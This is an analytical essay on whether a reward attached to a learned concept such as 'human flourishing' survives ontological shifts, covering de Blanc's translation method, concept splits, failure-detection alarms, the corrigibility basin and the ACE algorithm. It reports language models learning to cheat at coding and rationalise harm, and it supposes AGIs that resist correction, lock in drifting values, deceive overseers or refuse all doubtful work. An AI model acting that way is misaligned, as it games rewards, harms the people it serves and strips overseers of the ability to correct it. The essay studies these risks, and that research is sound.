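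Khursheed and colleagues also trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of new tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent, and the rule-trained models learned to cheat too. About a quarter of the training rewarded them for good answers to questions about the rules, but this didn't reduce their cheating on code. That result is discouraging for a concept reward, because it suggests that rewarding a value in one kind of situation may not maintain it in another. However, the rules had some lasting effect outside coding. After the same coding rewards, the rule-trained models cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the training.

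In the models that learned to answer harmful requests, training left the rule against harm in place but narrowed what counted as harm. Before 92 percent of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34 percent for the original model. One such argument was that using stolen credit cards was acceptable because it didn't physically hurt anyone.

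## What happens when the concept splits or stops making sense?

Harmful rewards narrowed some language models' idea of harm. A brain-like AGI's idea of human flourishing could change through ordinary learning, even if engineers can still find the concept and its valence has held. The things the AGI associates with flourishing may stop occurring together, or it may come to explain people in terms that leave the old concept out. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to things that its new picture of the world no longer contains. (In representational drift, by contrast, the concept moves to other units but keeps its meaning.)

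### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) states the problem mathematically. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which outcomes meet the goal. Programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't change when the model does. But the agent would then care about its thermometer reading rather than the temperature, and might tamper with the thermometer.

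De Blanc's models each have a finite list of states. At every step the agent picks an action x, moves to a new state and receives an observation. The table Tˣ gives the probability of each next state, and the table A gives the probability of each observation. The old model has T₀ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ and A₁. The goal is a function U that assigns a number to each old state, so it is undefined for the new states.

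De Blanc proposes translating each new state into old ones. The translation φ is a table in which φᵢⱼ is the probability that new state j corresponds to old state i. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to:

U_new(j) = Σᵢ φᵢⱼ U(i)

To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. It adjusts both until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible. For example, the agent could translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. The answer should match a prediction made directly in the new model. The program minimises the total mismatch:

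Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the KL divergence, added up over the starting states. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra matrix in the last two terms, but its dimensions don't fit, and de Blanc's description in words leaves it out.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the program was:

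| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only old square 4 had value, so only new square 5 gets any. The agent therefore walks to the right end of the longer corridor, which is surely what the programmers wanted.

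The same table produces the wrong behavior for a different goal. Suppose programmers want the agent to stand by a power socket two steps from the left end. In the old model that is square 3, so they give it a value of 1 and every other square 0. The socket is also at square 3 in the longer corridor, but the translation gives that square a value of 0.496 and square 4 a value of 1. The agent therefore goes to square 4, where there is no socket. Old square 3 was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right, and U doesn't record which of these facts the programmers cared about.

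The translated model also predicts poorly in the middle of the corridor. Stepping right from new square 2 always leads to square 3, but translating into the old model and back gives square 3 a probability of only 0.283 and square 4 a probability of 0.715. This step adds −ln 0.283 = 1.26 to the mismatch. The program also produced different translations from different random starting points, so an agent's new goal could depend on which run its programmers kept.

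A more basic limitation is that the method always produces an answer. It must map each new state to a mixture of old states, so the new state's value always lies between those of the worst and best old states. A goal about the happiness of ghosts would transfer to a model without ghosts by attaching to whatever behaved most like them. And if the new model included a kind of suffering worse than anything in the old one, the agent couldn't rate it lower than the worst old state.

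De Blanc called the method ad hoc, noted that it would take too much computation for large models, and hoped that other people would find better ones. The method also needs a list of states for each model and a value for every old state, whereas a brain-like AGI would have a tangle of learned patterns with a valence on one of them. The corridor example is still a useful warning, because the translation goes wrong as soon as the goal depends on the part that changed, even though the old and new models are about as similar as two different models can be.

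### Diamonds after nuclear physics

One way to try to avoid these problems is to choose a goal with an exact definition. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had practically unlimited computing power. The amount of diamond is defined as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky chose this goal because it involves no complicated human values. If nobody can specify even this agent, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle.

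A companion entry, *Ontology identification*, supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI's world model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers write code that counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the AI discovers that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. If its new model has no objects of type 6, the count is zero whatever the AI does.

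We would expect a sensible agent to decide that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and to carry on. The entry calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a formula for it.

Suppose instead that the AI is forbidden to change its model and may consider only universes made of classical atoms. It can't explain nuclear experiments directly, so its simplest remaining theory is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. The only diamonds it recognises are now in the imaginary world that contains the computer. It would try to increase the number of those diamonds, and we can't predict what it would do to our world in the process.

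Rebinding also raises questions that didn't arise under the old concept, such as whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky allows any number of neutrons, but he could only do so because physicists had already discovered them. *Ontology identification* compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who thinks of minds as indivisible can apply the word "person" without much trouble. Once they know that minds have parts, the facts about chimpanzees don't settle the question. They have to decide how much to care about a creature that has some of the parts, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but no complex language.

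A real AGI probably wouldn't lose its concept of diamond so abruptly. It would model the world at several levels, as engineers think about wings when they design an aeroplane and atoms when they choose the paint. Jewellers went on recognising diamonds after physicists discovered the nucleus, and new physics is likewise unlikely to change an AGI's concept of flourishing much. But the entry also warns that an AI may change how it represents things long before it discovers any physics, simply because it finds a more efficient way. If an AGI found a better way to predict people than by thinking about their hopes and choices, its concept of flourishing could split or stop making sense fairly early.

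People have milder crises of this kind. Some feel that if everything is atoms, there is no room for love or free will. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes asks why he should want an AGI to avoid manipulating people, rather than want something that makes sense, if the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a confused picture of free will. He leaves the question for another time, half-joking that people are luckily not good enough at philosophy to go insane. This may not protect an AGI, which might be better at philosophy.

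### When the parts of a concept separate

A concept can also fail while everything it refers to still exists. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Alexander, 2018) uses strength as an example. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, so "strong" is a useful word, but the person with the strongest arms rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries are happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries for positive emotion, and African countries for how meaningful people find their lives.

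Alexander imagines a child learning the word "happy" from clear cases. Her parents tell her that a millionaire with a loving family is happy and that a prisoner in constant pain is sad. Different rules fit these examples equally well. One child might learn to judge happiness mostly by how people rate their lives, and another mostly by how often people feel good. The two children could agree about 99.9 percent of cases and never notice the difference until someone asked whether Finns are happier than Costa Ricans.

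An AGI could learn "flourishing" in the same way. Suppose that in its training material people who flourish feel good, run their own lives and have human bodies, while people in a famine or a prison camp at least lack the first two. Three AGIs might give these features different weights:

| Case | 0.6 on feeling good, 0.2 on each other feature | 0.6 on running their own lives, 0.2 on each other feature | 0.6 on human bodies, 0.2 on each other feature |
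|---|---|---|---|
| A thriving town today | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contented uploaded minds that govern themselves | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| People altered to be content with whatever they are told to do | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An uploaded mind is a person's mind running as a computer program. All three AGIs would pass any test that used only thriving towns. Given the power to bring about either of the other futures, one would prefer the uploaded minds, another would prefer the altered people, and the third, which cares most about feeling good, would have no preference. Engineers who attach value to "human flourishing" don't choose among these weights, and probably can't find them by inspecting the network. Byrnes accepts that an AGI built on his plan might stop people from turning themselves into something else, since transhuman flourishing may not match the concept very well.

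Uploading would also make it unclear how to count lives, such as whether a contented mind copied a million times in an afternoon amounts to a million flourishing lives. Alexander notes that some moral theories agree well enough when it is hard to create and destroy people, but give very different advice once it becomes easy.

How much the split matters depends on how the features are related in the futures the AGI can reach. Suppose it picks the plan that makes people feel best out of a million, and that feeling good and running one's own life both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. As before, the winning plan scores about 4.86 on average for feeling good. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, the plan also scores 0.9 × 4.86 = 4.37 on average for running one's own life, which is still high. If they are unrelated, it scores 0, no better than a random plan. If technology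 has made removing people's choices the easiest way to please them, and the correlation is −0.9, it scores −4.37.

Alexander suspects that morality is more like the last case, and compares it to the railway map of the San Francisco Bay Area. Between two central stations, it doesn't matter which line you take, because several lines share track. Beyond those stations, the lines separate, and one ends in Richmond while another ends in Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Everyday life is like the shared track, and someone who has always tried to follow both lines at once will find either destination repugnant.

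One reader concluded that people should stay in situations where moral theories agree and avoid any plan that only one theory recommends. Another pointed out that this advice is easy to follow for people who lack the power to do anything else, but less helpful with AI that could reshape the world.

### What a value-edited AGI might do

Byrnes's example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is an AGI that values corrigibility and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so fits some of what people mean by helpfulness and conflicts with the rest. A person in that position would keep thinking about it and notice how each possibility made them feel, until they came to some view. Byrnes doesn't know what the AGI would do, and thinks it would depend on the details of its code. There are at least four possibilities:

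- It could follow one fragment of the concept. An AGI that mostly associates flourishing with feeling good would make people feel good, whatever happened to their freedom.
- It could form a preference almost at random. If two futures score 2.51 and 2.49, the choice may depend on which associations happen to be active at the time. An AGI that protects its desires could then make an accidental preference permanent.
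- It could dislike everything. If every available future clashes with some part of the concept, and clashes count heavily, the AGI may sit and do nothing until less scrupulous AGIs overtake it.
- It could drop the confused concept and build better ones, which would start with a valence of zero. It would then understand people better than ever and be indifferent to them.

The indifferent AGI is perhaps the least intuitive case. Suppose "human flourishing" has a valence of 5 and a weight of 0.5 in the AGI's thought about a water filter, so it adds 2.5 to the thought's score. The AGI then learns to think about people using new concepts from neuroscience and economics, and the weight of the old concept falls to 0.05. The concept now adds only 0.25, so the AGI chooses a week of chess problems, which scores 0.3. The engineers' edit is still in place, and a check of the valence would still show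 5.

Temporal-difference learning might repair some of this. If the AGI often thought of a new concept and then the old one, perhaps by thinking "this is what people used to call flourishing", the new concept would gain valence too. But this works only if the AGI makes the connection and its desires can still change. Engineers who had frozen the desires to protect the edit would also block the repair. Allowing the updates is also risky, because the AGI might connect the wrong new concept to the old one.

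The wiki entry *Ontological crisis* describes a similarly wide range of outcomes. An AGI could be an existential risk if it keeps acting on its old goals after they have stopped making sense, or it could lose all ability to understand the world, in which case it would be no threat.

### Why approving words seem safe

Byrnes thinks an illusion about approving words explains why many people feel that "flourishing" could never go this badly wrong. They reason that a drugged or enslaved population obviously isn't flourishing.

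Some words carry a judgement as well as a description. "Firm" and "obstinate" can describe the same behaviour, but "obstinate" is a criticism. "Flourishing" is in large part a synonym for "good", as are "helpfulness" and "human values". When someone asks whether the people in a strange future are flourishing, we imagine that future from several angles, notice how we feel about it, and say yes if it seems good. Suppose a town gives everyone a pill that erases their grief for the dead. Many people would feel uneasy and say that something had gone wrong, even if nobody had ever taught them that flourishing includes grief.

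The word therefore seems to extend correctly to every new case only because the person applying it uses all of their moral reactions each time. An AGI with a value edit would have its learned associations but not the drives that produce those reactions. Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that seem surprisingly blatant to us. Giving the AGI human-like social drives might fix this, but that is a different plan from attaching reward to a learned concept.

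An AGI could probably predict what people would say about the pill, since it needs a good model of people anyway. This helps only if the valence is attached to the prediction. An AGI that valued "whatever people would call flourishing" could use its predictions to judge new cases, but it could also raise its score by changing what people are willing to say.

### Do values generalise well?

Beren Millidge, another alignment researcher, expects the opposite of what Byrnes does. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) argues against the common pessimistic view that as an AI becomes more capable, its abilities will extend to new situations but its good values won't. Millidge's reason is that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so good judgement should extend further than ability. Millidge also argues that because people discuss values constantly,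 a system that learns to predict what people write will learn those values mostly as a by-product.

Millidge gives several reasons. The reward model in language-model training is often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a much larger one, and it works well. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine. Checking a proof is easier than finding one. Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it, and few come from mistaking bad situations for good ones. Young children know very well what they want long before they can do much to get it.

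The point about small reward models is encouraging for a concept reward because it suggests that a simple detector can find values in a world model that already represents them. Millidge adds that such a model may still have flaws that an AI could find by optimising against it, as happened in the overoptimisation experiments. Treating every uncertain case as bad is reasonable when the AI can fall back on familiar options, but in a future where everything is unfamiliar, it produces an AGI that dislikes everything. Uploaded minds also lack the exact standard of correctness that proofs have.

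The other two arguments are weaker. People have made terrible moral mistakes about situations right in front of them, such as believing that slavery is fine, an example Byrnes mentions. The argument about children arguably supports Byrnes's position. A toddler reacts at once to a new food or a new kind of unfairness because of innate drives, which the AGI would lack.

One test is to ask a language model whether some bizarre future counts as human flourishing. It usually gives a sensible answer. Byrnes replies that such futures aren't new to the model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. That's fair, but it also weakens examples like the uploaded minds, because novelists have written about uploading for decades, and an AGI that had read their novels would know roughly how people feel about it. Byrnes's real worry is about things nobody has imagined,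 just as an ancient Egyptian couldn't have imagined today's world, and nobody can put those in a test.

The commenter who cited slavery as evidence against innate compassion also thought that an AGI could do much of what Byrnes says only people can. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions from human text and later training. The commenter argued that much of human morality comes from culture in any case. Hardly anyone before the 18th century had the utilitarian intuition that everyone's welfare matters equally, but some people now feel it strongly because they have thought about the arguments so often. The commenter would rather see the world ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus than by a randomly chosen human.

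Byrnes answered that today's language models are basically fine because they learn by imitating people, but that he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to learn that way. He also thinks culture works on people through their drives. Movements for universal compassion draw on a compassion that people already feel, and no movement has ever formed around whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. But he said he might have been thinking in the wrong way about the illusion of approving words, and was still mulling it over.

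Experiments with language models give Millidge's side some support. Jagadeesh and colleagues, whose model kept more of its good behaviour after harmful training, also tested how far good behaviour spreads. They devoted 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data to good conduct. The model scored higher than an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 separately designed tests and significantly lower on only three. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In another run, the 5 percent consisted only of conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming.

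So training on good conduct in one area can improve conduct in quite different ones. But all these tests were about situations that people already understand, and most of those situations appeared in the models' training data. The results are evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but we can't conclude from them that it would carry over to an unfamiliar world.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* raises an objection unrelated to confusion. Training favours simple patterns, which helps intelligent behaviour generalise beyond training. It helps good values less, because an AI can understand exactly what its supervisors want and still want something else. Attaching value to a concept is meant to close this gap between understanding and wanting. If it did, the AGI's goodness would depend mainly on how well it understood the concept, and Millidge's argument would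 apply more strongly to this AGI than to an AI that had learned its goals from reward.

### Concepts precise enough to last

If vague concepts break, engineers might look for an exact one. Byrnes associates this hope with the researcher Jeremy Gillen and with some of the people who work on natural abstractions, and says it is "not obviously doomed". He would need a concept that meets three conditions:

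1. It is precise, both in the present world and in any future that the AGI could bring about.
2. It is safe for a powerful AGI to want single-mindedly.
3. An AGI that wanted it would help society withstand other AGIs that were out of control.

He knows of no concept that meets all three. Diamond comes close on precision, but an AGI that wanted only diamond would take people apart for their carbon. Switching itself off at once might be a safe and fairly precise goal for an AGI, but an AGI with that goal would protect nobody. An AGI that wanted flourishing might do some good, but the concept isn't precise.

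Byrnes thinks some supporters of natural abstractions overlook how hard it is for a concept to stay precise in every possible future. To decide whether a new technology is good, an AGI has to judge the world that would exist after people adopted it, and that world's natural concepts may differ from ours. "Death" is a fairly sharp concept now, but if people kept backup copies of their minds, someone could lose a week of memories, or run as two copies and lose one, and it wouldn't be clear whether anybody had died.

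A vague idea can sometimes become exact without losing its use. "Hot" first described a feeling and later a temperature, and the concept of temperature has survived several revolutions in physics. In 2022, the alignment researcher Abram Demski tried to make the idea of agency similarly exact, building on earlier work by Yudkowsky. In his account, something is an agent if an observer can predict the outcome it will bring about better than the actions it will take. For example, you may be confident that a chess master will win without knowing which move they will play next.

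In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes finds the definition intriguing but doubts it would protect anyone. It captures part of the ordinary idea of agency but omits the part that matters for safety. If an AGI brainwashed a person into wanting paperclips, and the person then made a brilliant and unpredictable plan to get them, the person would still count as an agent. An AGI that wanted to preserve people's agency in this sense would therefore have no reason to avoid changing what they want.

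### How bad would a failure be?

Most alignment researchers expect an AGI that exploits a badly written reward function to hide its intentions, get rid of people and fill the galaxy with whatever scores highest. They agree much less about what an AGI would do if the concept it was rewarded for split or stopped making sense. Some expect the same outcome, while others expect the AGI to go wrong slowly, make philosophical mistakes, or produce a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes cites an argument between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and expects blatant failures, and Paul Christiano, who expects something milder.

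Byrnes leans towards Habryka's side because he thinks that approving words make people overconfident, and that most of our intuitions about what is good rest on concepts so confused that a better understanding of the world would destroy them. He admits that the second reason is more of a "vibe" than an argument. He also warns against taking comfort in the phrase "philosophical mistake", since "it is fine to torture hundreds of billions of animals" would also count as one.

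An AGI that pursues only one feature of flourishing does nearly as well as one that pursues them all if the features stay strongly correlated, but it does serious harm if they conflict. The features would mostly stay correlated for an AGI working on hospitals or crop yields in a world much like ours, but they could easily conflict for one able to redesign people's minds. Byrnes assumes that a powerful AGI will change the world so much that it can't avoid unfamiliar situations. Someone who expects AGI to stick to familiar kinds of work for years has good reason to be more hopeful, at least about those years.

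A mild failure could also get worse with time, if the AGI protected its slightly wrong version of flourishing before people could correct it.

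## Can the system notice that its concept is failing, and what should it do then?

Engineers would have a better chance of correcting a slightly wrong version of flourishing if they knew when the concept had begun to break down. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could watch an AGI's thoughts and recognise such moments. He suggests four signs to look for:

- A thought assessor becomes uncertain. If it outputs a range of likely scores, the range might be 0.93 to 0.97 for a thriving town, but 0.2 to 0.9 for a town where a pill has erased everyone's grief.
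- Assessors diverge in a new way. If helpfulness and honesty rise and fall together in nearly every familiar plan, a plan that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other is suspicious.
- The reward prediction error keeps changing sign. The pill seems better than expected when the AGI thinks about relief from pain, and worse when it thinks about the forgotten dead. Byrnes compares this to feeling torn.
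- The world model settles into a state that it rates as very improbable, which suggests that the AGI is confused.

The last sign would also appear when the AGI meets something that is merely new. An AGI that saw its first platypus might be very surprised even though its concept of flourishing still worked. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) similarly point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that a detector for unfamiliar inputs should ignore those on which the competing versions of a concept still agree. All four signs could be absent if the AGI has come to think about people in other terms and hardly uses the old concept. To catch that, engineers would have to track how often the concept is active.

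### Several detectors instead of one

One way to measure uncertainty is to fit an ensemble, a group of detectors trained for the same task, and see whether they agree. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, list the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the uses of a diverse ensemble. Suppose engineers fit five detectors for flourishing to the same labelled clips:

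| Case | Scores from the five detectors | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thriving town | 0.94, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.014 |
| A famine | 0.03, 0.05, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.014 |
| A town where a pill has erased grief | 0.91, 0.22, 0.75, 0.38, 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| A prosperous-looking village of secret captives | 0.92, 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.014 |

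An alarm that goes off when the standard deviation exceeds 0.1 would detect the problem with the pill but not the one with the captives. All five detectors learned from people who judged villages by how they looked, so they all make the same mistake about the captives.

Agreement can still be a good guide. In the secret-word game, activation oracles were far more reliable when most of their answers matched. But most answers matched in fewer than a fifth of cases, so a system that acted only on such agreement would usually do nothing.

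Daniels and colleagues tested whether small language models could tell real successes from faked measurements, for example when sensors report that a diamond is still in its vault. The best existing method had an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamond task and 0.961 on a task with written stories. These are high scores, but the method uses traces from failed tampering attempts, which a capable AGI might not leave.

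Newer language models can also miss signs that a description doesn't fit. One researcher gave Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, a riddle based on the story that Diogenes held up a plucked chicken in response to Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. In the riddle, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. The model recognised the story about Diogenes but never considered that the fellow might be a chicken. This is only one prompt, it was designed to mislead, and plenty of people would fail it too. But an AGI could likewise reason well about a description of the future that left out what mattered most.

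### Refusing doubtful plans

The simplest response to an alarm is to make the valence of the doubtful thought negative, so that the AGI drops it. If this happened too often, the AGI would do nothing. Byrnes doesn't consider that dangerous unless someone has put the AGI in charge during an emergency, such as a fire on an aeroplane. A hesitant first AGI could still do important work, such as designing safer successors.

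But the AGI couldn't do much of this work if it dropped every unfamiliar idea. Suppose a project takes 100 unfamiliar steps, none of them has a substitute, and the alarm blocks each with a probability of 5 percent. The AGI would complete only 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.6 percent of such projects. To raise that to 82 percent, developers would have to cut the blocking rate to 0.2 percent. Byrnes expects developers to keep reducing the caution until the AGI becomes useful, and it's unclear whether the remaining caution would be enough for safety.

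In the comments on Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017), one reader suggested a more gradual rule. The AGI would score each outcome several standard deviations below its best estimate, and subtract more as it compared more plans, because the top-scoring plan in a wide search is likely to be one it has overrated. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the town with the pill falls from 0.56 to 0.06, while the thriving town only falls from 0.95 to 0.92. This rule would give the AGI a reason to find out more about a promising but doubtful plan, since less uncertainty would mean a higher score. But the village of captives would still score 0.90, and a planner that avoids disagreement will tend to find plans like that one, which all the detectors overrate.

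### Stopping to ask people

Engineers could instead have the program halt the AGI and print its activations. They would then work out what it was thinking about and enter a value by hand. Byrnes calls this example slightly silly, because he doubts that interpretability tools will be good enough. The AGI may be thinking about something no person has a word for, which would make its thought harder to check than a picture that an image classifier is unsure about.

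The system would also raise a lot of alarms. At 0.3 seconds a thought, an AGI has 288,000 thoughts a day. If one in 10,000 sets off a false alarm, people must deal with about 29 a day for each AGI. If the concept really fails in only one thought in a million, there will be about 100 false alarms for each real failure, and people may stop looking carefully.

*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) estimates that useful AGI work would probably involve billions or trillions of judgements about plans. A learned imitation of the supervisor would therefore have to make nearly all of them, and it might come to differ from the real person. It also couldn't judge a plan to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", Byrnes's invented example, because the supervisor has no idea what those are. One commenter replied that the AGI must have built the idea out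 of simpler ones, so it could explain the simpler ideas in turn. That might work for physics, but the AGI would also be choosing how to explain the plan it wanted approved.

Byrnes thinks people already consult imitations of this kind. In his example, Alex is proud of his honesty, partly because he admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking well of him, but dislikes the plan because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval diverged from what was good. Byrnes answered that he has no alignment plan yet and is studying the human case for ideas.

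*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* continues the argument as a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. The pessimist says that people stop thinking and behaving sensibly when they lack real contact with others or have unchecked power over them. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years in power in Singapore. One politician is weak evidence about how a machine far more powerful than everyone around it would behave. The optimist also suggests that engineers might find and adjust whatever makes people need contact with others.

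### An AGI that wants to ask

People who sincerely want to help ask questions without an alarm to prompt them. An AGI that sincerely wanted to help could use all its intelligence to notice doubtful cases, explain them in terms its supervisor understands, and learn when the supervisor would rather not be interrupted. This would avoid most of the problems with printing out activations.

But "ask when in doubt" is itself a learned concept, and it could fail in new situations too. The AGI would have to decide what to do if its supervisor were drunk, confused or dead, and which questions were leading. Byrnes wanted a safeguard that would work even if the AGI's motives were wrong, and a safeguard that is one of those motives doesn't provide that.

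### Do helpful motives repair themselves?

Christiano argued in 2017 that an AGI that wants to help its supervisor would tend to correct errors in that desire. Even if it knows only roughly what the supervisor wants, it can tell that the supervisor would want it to understand better, so it should welcome corrections and build successors more helpful than itself. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction", meaning that engineers only have to get the AGI's motivation close to right and the AGI will correct the rest.

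The basin argument applies to an AGI that wants what its supervisor wants, which includes the AGI being correctable. Christiano thinks the argument would fail for an AGI that accepts correction only because that serves values it believes it shares with its supervisor. A small difference in values would then make them adversaries. An AGI that values its own concept of flourishing is in this position, so the basin argument gives little support to a value edit aimed at flourishing.

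Yudkowsky denies that the basin exists for powerful systems. He expects such systems to care about outcomes, which would give them a reason to resist correction. He also warns that a system may seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than people, then reconsider the same principle once it is smarter and behave in extreme ways. Christiano replies that the principle would shape how the AGI reasons, so the AGI wouldn't consider it as an explicit rule. He also argues that predicting whether someone would object to being misled is easier than inventing a clever deception, and that a smarter AGI should be better at this prediction. But he concedes that corrigibility learned from examples could fail in unfamiliar situations.

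Byrnes doubts both positions. He thinks an AGI could care about both outcomes and how it behaves and still remain stable, contrary to Yudkowsky. He also disagrees with Christiano, because he thinks some errors would damage the correction process itself, such as errors in the AGI's understanding of what it means for a person to want something, in its understanding of how people communicate, or in its inclination to check itself.

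A small model shows why these errors matter more. Suppose each round of learning adds 1 unit of error to the AGI's motives, and the AGI then finds and fixes a share w of the error from earlier rounds:

new error = (1 − w) × old error + 1

If each round adds one unit of new error and the AGI fixes a fraction w of its old errors, the total error settles at 1/w. When the AGI fixes half of its old errors each round, the total settles near 2 wherever it started, which is Christiano's basin of attraction. If the AGI becomes less inclined to check itself and w falls to 0.05, the error climbs to 20, and if w reaches 0, the error grows without limit. The basin therefore exists only if something keeps w from falling, and Byrnes, who leans towards pessimism, isn't convinced that the AGI's own preferences would.

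One commenter compared the AGI to a space probe that engineers can reprogram by radio. They can fix almost any mistake, but if they send software that stops the probe from receiving signals, they can't fix anything after that. Others disagreed about how many such mistakes there are. One side argued that if an AGI's motives can drift in a million independent directions, it seems unlikely that all of them are safe. The reply was that learning probably changes a system in relatively few directions, so the system might need to be stable only in those.

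Gillen (2025) makes a more practical objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. Engineers can test an AGI only before it has done years of research and redesigned itself. They will fix the problems they can see and then run out of evidence, and training against a visible problem may just teach the AGI to pass the test. A helpful AGI wouldn't solve this, because it would also be guessing what it will want after such changes. Gillen compares the engineers to someone testing a cargo ship on a lake, who can fix every leak and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To make the ship strong enough, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

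Gillen reports some success in persuading Harms and Herd, who had both relied on a version of the basin. Supporters of testing answer that each problem they fix still improves the odds. Gillen agrees but expects the improvement to level off quickly, and calls failure "near guaranteed" based on imagining many flaws that tests would miss. Gillen admits this is a rough way to estimate a probability, but the objection itself seems right for a concept like flourishing, because an AGI can't warn people about a split in the concept that will appear only in a world that neither it nor they have imagined.

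### Keeping several versions of the concept

Instead of freezing a concept, the system can keep refining it as the world changes. Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher at Aligned AI, calls this concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from one context to a more general one.

Aligned AI illustrated the problem with photographs of faces. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written across it and every other face has SAD. The system is then given a smiling face marked SAD. An ordinary classifier would probably classify it by the writing, which is easier to recognise. Armstrong's algorithm instead learns two classifiers that both fit the labels, one for expressions and one for words, and a person can choose between them by labelling one photograph on which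 they disagree.

Daniels and colleagues published a full version, ACE (short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). With two detectors, it works as follows:

1. Train both detectors to fit the labelled examples.
2. Run them on unlabelled examples, and find those on which they are most likely to disagree, in each direction.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently about those examples, while still fitting the labels.
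4. Repeat the last two steps, choosing the examples afresh each time.
5. Use a few new labels to decide which detector to keep.

If the detectors assign probabilities p₁ and p₂ to the concept being present, the chance that the first rejects an example and the second accepts it is (1 − p₁) × p₂. When the program selects such an example, it adds this loss:

−log(1 − p₁) − log p₂

For p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.8, the chance is 0.56 and the loss is 0.58. Training lowers the loss by moving p₁ towards 0 and p₂ towards 1. This makes both detectors confident, so their dividing lines tend to fall where there are few examples. Daniels and colleagues hope that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such gaps, a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

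Engineers set how many examples the program pushes apart by specifying the smallest share on which they expect the two concepts to differ. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and a share of 10 percent, it would pick 50 in each direction. According to Daniels and colleagues, two earlier methods work best with larger shares. The method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) works best when the concepts differ on half the examples, and the one in *Agree to Disagree* (2023) works best when they differ on all of them.

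For a flourishing detector, the labelled clips might be the narrated festival and the traffic jam, which can't distinguish flourishing from the spoken phrase. If the unlabelled footage includes silent festivals and lectures in empty halls, ACE could separate the two concepts even if no engineer had thought of the confound. This is its main advantage over balancing the clips by hand. But the footage must contain cases where one concept occurs without the other, and it can't include situations that haven't happened yet.

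### What the tests found

An early version of the algorithm was right 92.5 percent of the time on the photographs of faces when the word and the expression conflicted in 10 percent of the unlabelled images. Mostly random behaviour could reach 75 percent.

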